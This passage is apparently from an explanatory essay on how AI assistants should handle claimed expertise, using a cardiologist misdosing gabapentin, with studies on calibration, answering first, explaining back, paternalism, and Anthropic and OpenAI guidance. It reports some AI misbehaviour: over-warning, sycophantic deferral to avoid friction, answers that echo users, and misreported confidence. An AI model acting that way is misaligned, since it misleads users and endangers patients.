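Only the AI's overcautious probabilities improved people's calibration. Among people who saw them, calibration error, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and how often they were right, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Taking square roots, that is a fall from roughly 25 to 20 percentage points. At the start, people in all three groups were right about 70% of the time, but nearly half the probabilities they gave were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The people shown overcautious probabilities seem to have copied the AI's caution without learning which cells were difficult, because their ability to tell cancerous cells from healthy ones improved no more than it did in the other groups.

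With this method, people learned best from the probabilities that least accurately reflected the AI's confidence. The researchers reject secretly misreporting a model's confidence, and propose keeping its real probability available alongside any version meant for teaching. Neither experiment tested experts, and general caution is not quite what the cardiologist needs. She should be much less sure about gabapentin, but probably not about digoxin.

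### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who write down an answer before seeing the AI's can't simply adopt its view as their own. According to *AI Watchdog*, writing an answer first usually reduces overreliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three broadly similar methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

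*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters if physicians answer before or after consulting an AI. The 70 participants, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, each had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases in that field. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary medical references, then sent the AI both the case and their answers and decided whether to revise them.

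The physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards, while those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, so answering first seems to have lowered physicians' scores there. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance too.

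The researchers measured accuracy but not calibration. In both groups, at least 96% of physicians said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. Among those who answered first, consulting the AI lowered the score on the diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases, so at least some of the confidence was probably misplaced.

Having physicians answer first may have worked less well because they then told the AI their answers, which influenced its own. The AI had been told to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. But in a sample of cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI hadn't seen a physician's answers, its list overlapped completely with a physician's only 3% of the time.

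A cardiologist can avoid this by writing down her answer but not sending it until the AI has given its own. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's opinion first when it tends to agree with users. A developer could also have the assistant answer the question without the user's opinion, then compare the two answers. But someone who has committed to an answer may cling to it, as He and colleagues' participants did. The physicians in Everett's trial had to decide whether to revise their answers, and even those who didn't discuss the case further with the AI changed something.

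### Explaining the answer back

The remaining method is to have users explain the AI's answer in their own words. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots, which they used to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. One chatbot was an ordinary assistant, and another asked users to explain what they had understood and then corrected them.

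Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 (93%) but scored 1.90 out of 3 (63%) on a written answer. Those who explained the concept back rated themselves lower, at 4.32 (86%), but scored higher, at 2.36 (79%). The gap between self-rating and score was about 30 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable.

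The experiment gives only modest support to explaining back itself. The difference in scores on the concept could be due to chance, and the explaining-back chatbot also differed from the ordinary one by giving shorter answers and offering quizzes and summaries. A chatbot that gave step-by-step hints produced the clearest improvement on the puzzle. Eleftheriou and colleagues say that explaining back took more mental effort, but their overall comparison of the four groups showed no reliable difference in workload.

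No experts took part, but Fisher and Keil's research suggests that the method could work with them, since graduates realized how much they had forgotten of their college subjects when they wrote explanations. A busy doctor might reasonably refuse to explain every answer to a chatbot. Explaining would be more worthwhile for a doctor who is about to treat many kidney patients and will need the principle again.

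### A reply to the cardiologist

A good reply to the cardiologist, who thinks the usual dose of gabapentin should be fine, might be:

> I'd recommend a lower dose. The kidneys clear gabapentin, so in advanced kidney disease the usual dose can build up and cause drowsiness and confusion. The usual dose might be reasonable for a drug that the liver clears, but I'm very confident that it isn't for gabapentin. The prescribing information lists doses by creatinine clearance. What is the patient's clearance, and are they on dialysis? A drug level or advice from nephrology that supports the usual dose could change my answer. I'm less sure that gabapentin is the best choice for this patient, so I'd ask nephrology about that too.

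The assistant uses medical language freely in its reply but still includes the basic fact about the kidneys. It disagrees in the first sentence, so she can't miss the correction among polite agreement. It then shows where her reasoning probably went wrong, which is the kind of explanation that lowered the estate agents' overconfidence. It states its confidence in each of two judgments separately and names a table she can check in a minute.

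Her opinion has little effect on the dose because the assistant has strong grounds for its answer. If it gives the usual dose a 1% chance of being right, a cardiologist who is right 70% of the time raises that only to

(0.01 ÷ 0.99) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.024, or a chance of about 2%

A nephrologist who is right 95% of the time would raise the probability to about 16%. That is still low, but high enough that the assistant should ask for her reasons before repeating its advice, in case she has information about the patient that it lacks.

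## Is adjusting caution to claimed expertise respectful or dangerous?

Adjusting caution to claimed expertise can be respectful or dangerous, depending on what the assistant changes. Using medical terms with a cardiologist is a harmless courtesy. But the assistant puts her patient at risk if it agrees with her more readily about kidneys, which are outside her specialty, or leaves out a fact because doctors usually know it. It isn't obvious that doing either shows her respect.

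### The case for answering professionals as professionals

A nurse who looks up doses 40 times a week doesn't need a reminder each time to consult a healthcare provider. Stock warnings waste her time and are condescending because they ignore what she has just said about herself.

Warnings can also make people less safe. Many hospitals use prescribing software that warns doctors about possible drug errors. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were sensible, because the alert didn't matter for that patient. But someone who dismisses alerts all day may also dismiss an important one.

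As an invented example, suppose an assistant gives a doctor 20 answers a day and only one needs a warning. If it adds warnings to that answer and one other, she reads 90% of them. If it adds a warning to every answer, she reads only 20%, so the extra caution makes her less likely to see the important one.

This is a good argument for fewer warnings, but it doesn't show that an assistant should use a person's job title to choose which ones to drop. A cardiologist may need a warning that a nephrologist doesn't.

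Guo and colleagues propose that an assistant for physicians should give more weight to its own uncertainty, so that an expert can correct it, while a tool for patients should hold to its answers because patients generally lack medical knowledge. The best reason for deferring more to physicians is that a physician has examined the patient and the assistant hasn't, so an assistant that never deferred would waste what she knows.

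Whether giving way is respectful depends on why the assistant does it. Guo and colleagues borrow a distinction from social psychology between normative influence, where people give in to avoid conflict, and informational influence, where they give in because someone else may know better. An assistant treats a doctor as an expert if it changes its answer because she probably has better information, but it is humouring her if it does so to avoid friction.

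The proposal adjusts the assistant to its audience, but a doctor's knowledge varies with the question. A hospital that installed the more flexible assistant would also give it to cardiologists asking about kidneys. The proposal could also serve patients poorly, since they can be wrong about pharmacology but usually know which tablets they took that morning. Guo and colleagues suggested only wrong answers to their models, so their experiments can't show that deferring to physicians would improve care.

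### The case for ignoring the title

People can falsely claim expertise to get help that an assistant would otherwise withhold. This is a good reason for caution about dangerous information, but it matters little for public information such as a gabapentin dose.

A stronger argument against deferring to claimed expertise is that even a true claim doesn't show where someone's competence ends, so deference removes a check when the user needs one. An assistant that agrees with a cardiologist about a dose changes nothing if she is right. But if she is wrong, its agreement feels like a second opinion, and she may be less likely to call a nephrologist than if she had never asked the assistant.

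An assistant shouldn't let a professional title settle a question, but ignoring the title altogether would also be a mistake. A specialist's opinion is evidence, and a real nephrologist's disagreement can be a good reason for the assistant to abandon an answer it was fairly sure of. If it made her argue for every elementary point, it would waste her time and sometimes persist in an error.

### Respect for a person and respect for her skill

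In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two attitudes that people easily confuse. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about someone, above all that they are a person. We owe this to everyone equally. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits, such as honesty or skill, and it comes in degrees. A patient can fully respect a surgeon as a person and still think he is a poor surgeon.

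Given this distinction, an assistant can doubt the cardiologist about gabapentin without insulting her. It has no grounds to esteem her skill at adjusting doses for kidney function, but it can still respect her as a person by telling her the truth, giving its reasons and trusting her to weigh them. Hiding its disagreement to protect her feelings would be closer to an insult, because it would treat her as someone who can't cope with being wrong.

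In Darwall's terms, recognition respect can be owed to a role, and the cardiologist's role gives her the authority to decide what to prescribe. The assistant should therefore leave the decision to her, but her authority doesn't make her right about how quickly failing kidneys clear a drug.

Doctors may not keep these attitudes apart in practice. Someone who has spent 20 years becoming a good doctor may feel a challenge to her judgment as a challenge to herself. The assistant should therefore be tactful, but it shouldn't agree with her just to spare her feelings, since they don't change the risk to her patient's kidneys.

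A better objection is that her expertise as a cardiologist does earn her some respect in adjacent fields. An assistant can show that respect by discussing the evidence with her at a level a layperson couldn't follow, while still disagreeing about the dose.

### When doubt is unjust

Doubting what someone says can wrong them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. One of her main examples comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury won't believe the truthful testimony of Tom Robinson, a Black defendant.

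Doubting a cardiologist about kidneys differs from prejudice if the doubt follows the evidence. Cardiologists have less training in kidney medicine than nephrologists, but an individual may be an exception. If a cardiologist says she has run a joint heart and kidney clinic for ten years, an assistant that gave this no weight would come close to the prejudice Fricker objects to, which she understands as a judgment that resists contrary evidence.

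An assistant could also be unfair in ways that nobody notices. Fuentes and Mueller found that some small models' internal estimates of a user's competence vary with details such as income. If an assistant set its caution by such an estimate, it might doubt one nurse and believe another for reasons unrelated to nursing. This is a serious argument against adjusting to a general impression of someone's expertise. It is easier to justify responding to the reasons and facts a user has given.

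Too much credibility can also be a burden. Fricker gives the example of a general practitioner whose patients expect answers to questions that call for a specialist's training. She also suggests that someone who is given too much credibility all his life may become so closed-minded and dogmatic that it damages him as a thinker. An assistant that always deferred to a doctor might gradually have the same effect. This idea resembles earned dogmatism, though, which replication experiments have only partly supported.

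### Is it paternalistic to warn an expert?

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. The philosopher Alvin Goldman extended the idea to what people know in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991). His leading example is a judge who keeps some evidence from the jury, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight. He argued that controlling information in this way is sometimes justified because it helps people reach the truth.

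Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gives a more precise definition in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). A practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with how people inquire, without consulting them, to improve what they believe. He defends some of these practices by arguing that people are overconfident about their own reliability and so won't choose the help they need. The cardiologist sounds like one of these people, but Ahlstrom-Vij would allow interference only if the evidence makes it highly likely that some people will end up better informed and nobody worse informed, and if no moral or other reason counts against it.

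The cardiologist can skip one sentence about kidneys, so it hardly interferes with her thinking. Requiring her to explain the answer back before she could see the dose would interfere a good deal. The evidence for such compulsory checks doesn't meet Ahlstrom-Vij's standard. For instance, physicians who had to answer before seeing an AI's analysis seem to have done worse on the final diagnosis and next steps.

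Leaving facts out for experts is closer to Goldman's courtroom than warning them is. When an assistant trims its answer for a doctor, it decides what she sees without her knowing. The assistant does this to save her time, not to improve her beliefs, so the omission falls outside Ahlstrom-Vij's definition. But the assistant still makes the decision without asking her, which is what critics of paternalism dislike most.

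The complaint about paternalism also depends on the person who receives the warning being the one who bears the risk. A lung specialist who smokes can reasonably refuse to hear about nicotine patches, because he is risking his own health. But the cardiologist is choosing a dose for someone else, who hasn't agreed to do without the warning.

### The same facts in a different tone

A third view is that an assistant can respect claimed expertise safely if it adapts its vocabulary and tone to the user but keeps the facts, and its scrutiny of the user's claims, the same for everyone. Yousefi and colleagues similarly describe their factual floor as "a floor on content, not a ceiling on adaptation".

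Giving everyone the same facts is sometimes wrong. In an experiment by Yousefi and colleagues on quitting smoking, every model mentioned prescription drugs less often to teenagers than to adults. GPT-5.5 mentioned them in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds, compared with 88% of its answers to the 40-year-olds and 68-year-olds. Telling models to include the same core facts for everyone narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. But US regulators haven't approved these drugs for adolescents, and an expert panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, considers the evidence on treating this age group insufficient. Closing the gap may therefore not be an improvement, and Yousefi and colleagues conclude that the required facts should take age into account.

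We can answer this objection by separating facts about the patient from facts about the adviser. The right treatment depends on the patient's age, pregnancy or kidney function, but not on the doctor's specialty. So the floor should vary from patient to patient but stay the same whichever doctor is asking. The two kinds of fact are hard to separate when the user is also the patient. If a user says he is a 68-year-old retired pharmacist who wants to stop smoking, his age may affect the treatment, but his profession affects only how to explain it.

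Constant scrutiny can mean that the assistant asks everyone what their objection rests on. It can't mean giving every objection equal weight, because a nephrologist's objections about kidneys are more likely to be right. A nephrologist will usually have a good answer. The cardiologist may have one too, and if she doesn't, she learns something about the limits of her knowledge.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their assistants

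Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its assistant, Claude, may give more latitude to someone asking about maximum medication doses if there is good evidence that the person is a doctor, but it should remember that people can pose as doctors. Anthropic also wants Claude to scrutinize requests to relax its caution more than requests to be more careful. A company that builds a product on Claude can tell it to trust users more, so a hospital's statement that its users are clinicians can count for more than a user's own claim.

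Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them. Anthropic suggests this mainly for deciding whether a request is too dangerous to help with, but it also works well for honest experts in neighbouring fields. Many of the doctors who might ask about gabapentin in kidney disease have little training in kidney medicine, so the best reply to the whole group mentions that the kidneys clear the drug.

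In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include giving honest opinions instead of what people want to hear, and saying when a plan looks mistaken while respecting the other person's right to decide. In the cardiologist's case, Claude would tell her plainly that the dose is too high and leave the decision to her.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A new part covers how models use context, such as memories and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them, and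 should state its assumption or ask if something is unclear or sensitive.

That distinction applies well to a stated profession. The cardiologist has said that she is a doctor, but if the assistant concludes from this that she knows how to dose gabapentin in kidney disease, it should treat that conclusion as an inference.

KIberblick also reports a principle that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. This would be a demanding standard for how assistants treat experts, and the five models that gave expert smokers fewer facts than novices might not have met it.

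OpenAI also wants its models to approach questions objectively by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users can ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume one just because they seem likely to welcome it. A doctor who says that the usual dose should be fine has given an opinion without asking the model to support it.

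*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on paternalism in which OpenAI rejects both models that follow instructions only literally and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model may raise overlooked consequences and help people reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz puts it more bluntly, saying that the AI should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them be foolish.

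That works for the Spec's example of an angry email that its writer might later regret. It works less well when someone else will take the drug. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A doctor who insists on a harmful dose after a clear warning is a hard case. The assistant can't stop her from prescribing, but it can decline to calculate a schedule for a dose it believes is dangerous, and suggest that she call a pharmacist.

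Assistants could also misuse a rule that OpenAI intended to guard against paternalism. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes as many instructions as possible "guidelines", which a model may set aside because of context, even if nobody asks it to. A stated profession could easily count as such context. But OpenAI also promised ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and ruled out personalisation that overrides anything stronger than a guideline. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left these "red line" principles unchanged. On a natural reading, a model answering a doctor may skip the beginner's explanation but must still mention the danger.

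These documents describe what the companies want, and their assistants may behave differently. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### What verification can settle

Some companies check users' credentials instead of relying on what users claim. OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant, asks American clinicians for the identification number that the US government issues to healthcare providers. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security specialists who verify their identity do defensive work with fewer automatic refusals. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it described a special access programme for vetted life-science institutions.

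Verification helps most where false claims do the most damage, although companies still have to monitor how people use the extra access.

It is much less help in deciding whether a real doctor is right about a neighbouring field. Each further check on the cardiologist would bring the assistant closer to what it needs to know:

| What the company checks | What it learns | What it still doesn't know |
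|---|---|---|
| Identity | Her name is genuine | Whether she is a doctor |
| Medical licence | She may practise medicine | Her specialty |
| Certificate in cardiology | She has passed an examination on the heart | How well she doses drugs for kidney patients |
| Record of her answers on kidney dosing | How often she is right about it | Whether this patient is unusual |

American states license doctors to practise medicine as a whole, so a cardiologist and a nephrologist can hold identical licences. Specialist certificates are narrower but can still mislead. American cardiologists normally certify in internal medicine first, and that examination includes some questions about kidneys. A company could truthfully record that a cardiologist has passed an examination covering kidney medicine, even if she passed it 20 years ago.

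Only the last row of the table describes demonstrated expertise on the question at issue, and none of the programmes described above seems to collect evidence of it. A hospital could record how often its pharmacists correct each doctor's doses, but doctors might resent the surveillance, and most would have too few corrections in any one area to show much.

Verification could even make matters worse if a company uses it for two purposes. A verified badge is a good reason to give a doctor information that the assistant withholds from the public. But if the badge also makes the assistant agree with her more readily about kidneys, the assistant is treating proof of her identity as evidence about a dose. Developers can avoid this by having the assistant use verification to decide what it will discuss, and judge her opinions by the reasons she gives.

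### How experts react to being questioned

There is little direct evidence on whether experts feel insulted when an assistant disagrees with them. In October 2026, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to public claims that AI is better informed than doctors. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports their view that casting AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise. A doctor could share their irritation at such comparisons and still be grateful when an assistant catches a wrong dose.

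Experiments have more often measured whether experts use advice than how they feel about it. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and that this made them less accurate. The professionals may have been confident in their own skill, or they may have distrusted algorithms.

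In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated the same advice on a case as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI. The internists and emergency doctors, for whom reading X-rays was closer to a neighbouring skill, did not. Perhaps experts resent AI advice less outside their own specialty because they have less pride at stake there. If so, an assistant has less reason to fear offending the cardiologist about kidneys than about hearts. But the AI hadn't contradicted anything the doctors had said, so they might react differently to being corrected.

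Doctors can take correction very well from a human colleague in a neighbouring field. *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit* (Lucian Leape and colleagues, 1999) describes a test in which a senior pharmacist joined doctors on their morning rounds in an intensive care unit and commented on their prescriptions. The doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations. Preventable injuries caused by prescribing errors fell by about two thirds, from 10.4 to 3.5 per 1,000 patient-days.

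Doctors accepted 99% of one pharmacist's recommendations but ignored at least half of the alerts in the software studies. The comparison is loose, because the pharmacist could keep quiet about trivial problems and the software couldn't, but this selectivity may explain much of the difference. The pharmacist also knew the patient, spoke up while the doctors were still deciding, and could discuss the reasons with them. An AI assistant can do some of this, but it isn't a colleague the doctors see every morning, and they may be less patient with it.

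None of these studies compared an assistant that questions experts with one that defers to them, so it is unknown how much questioning offends experts, if at all. The wording probably matters. Asking the cardiologist "Are you sure?" invites her to defend herself, but she wouldn't take "What is the patient's creatinine clearance?" as a comment on her competence, because one nephrologist might ask another the same thing.
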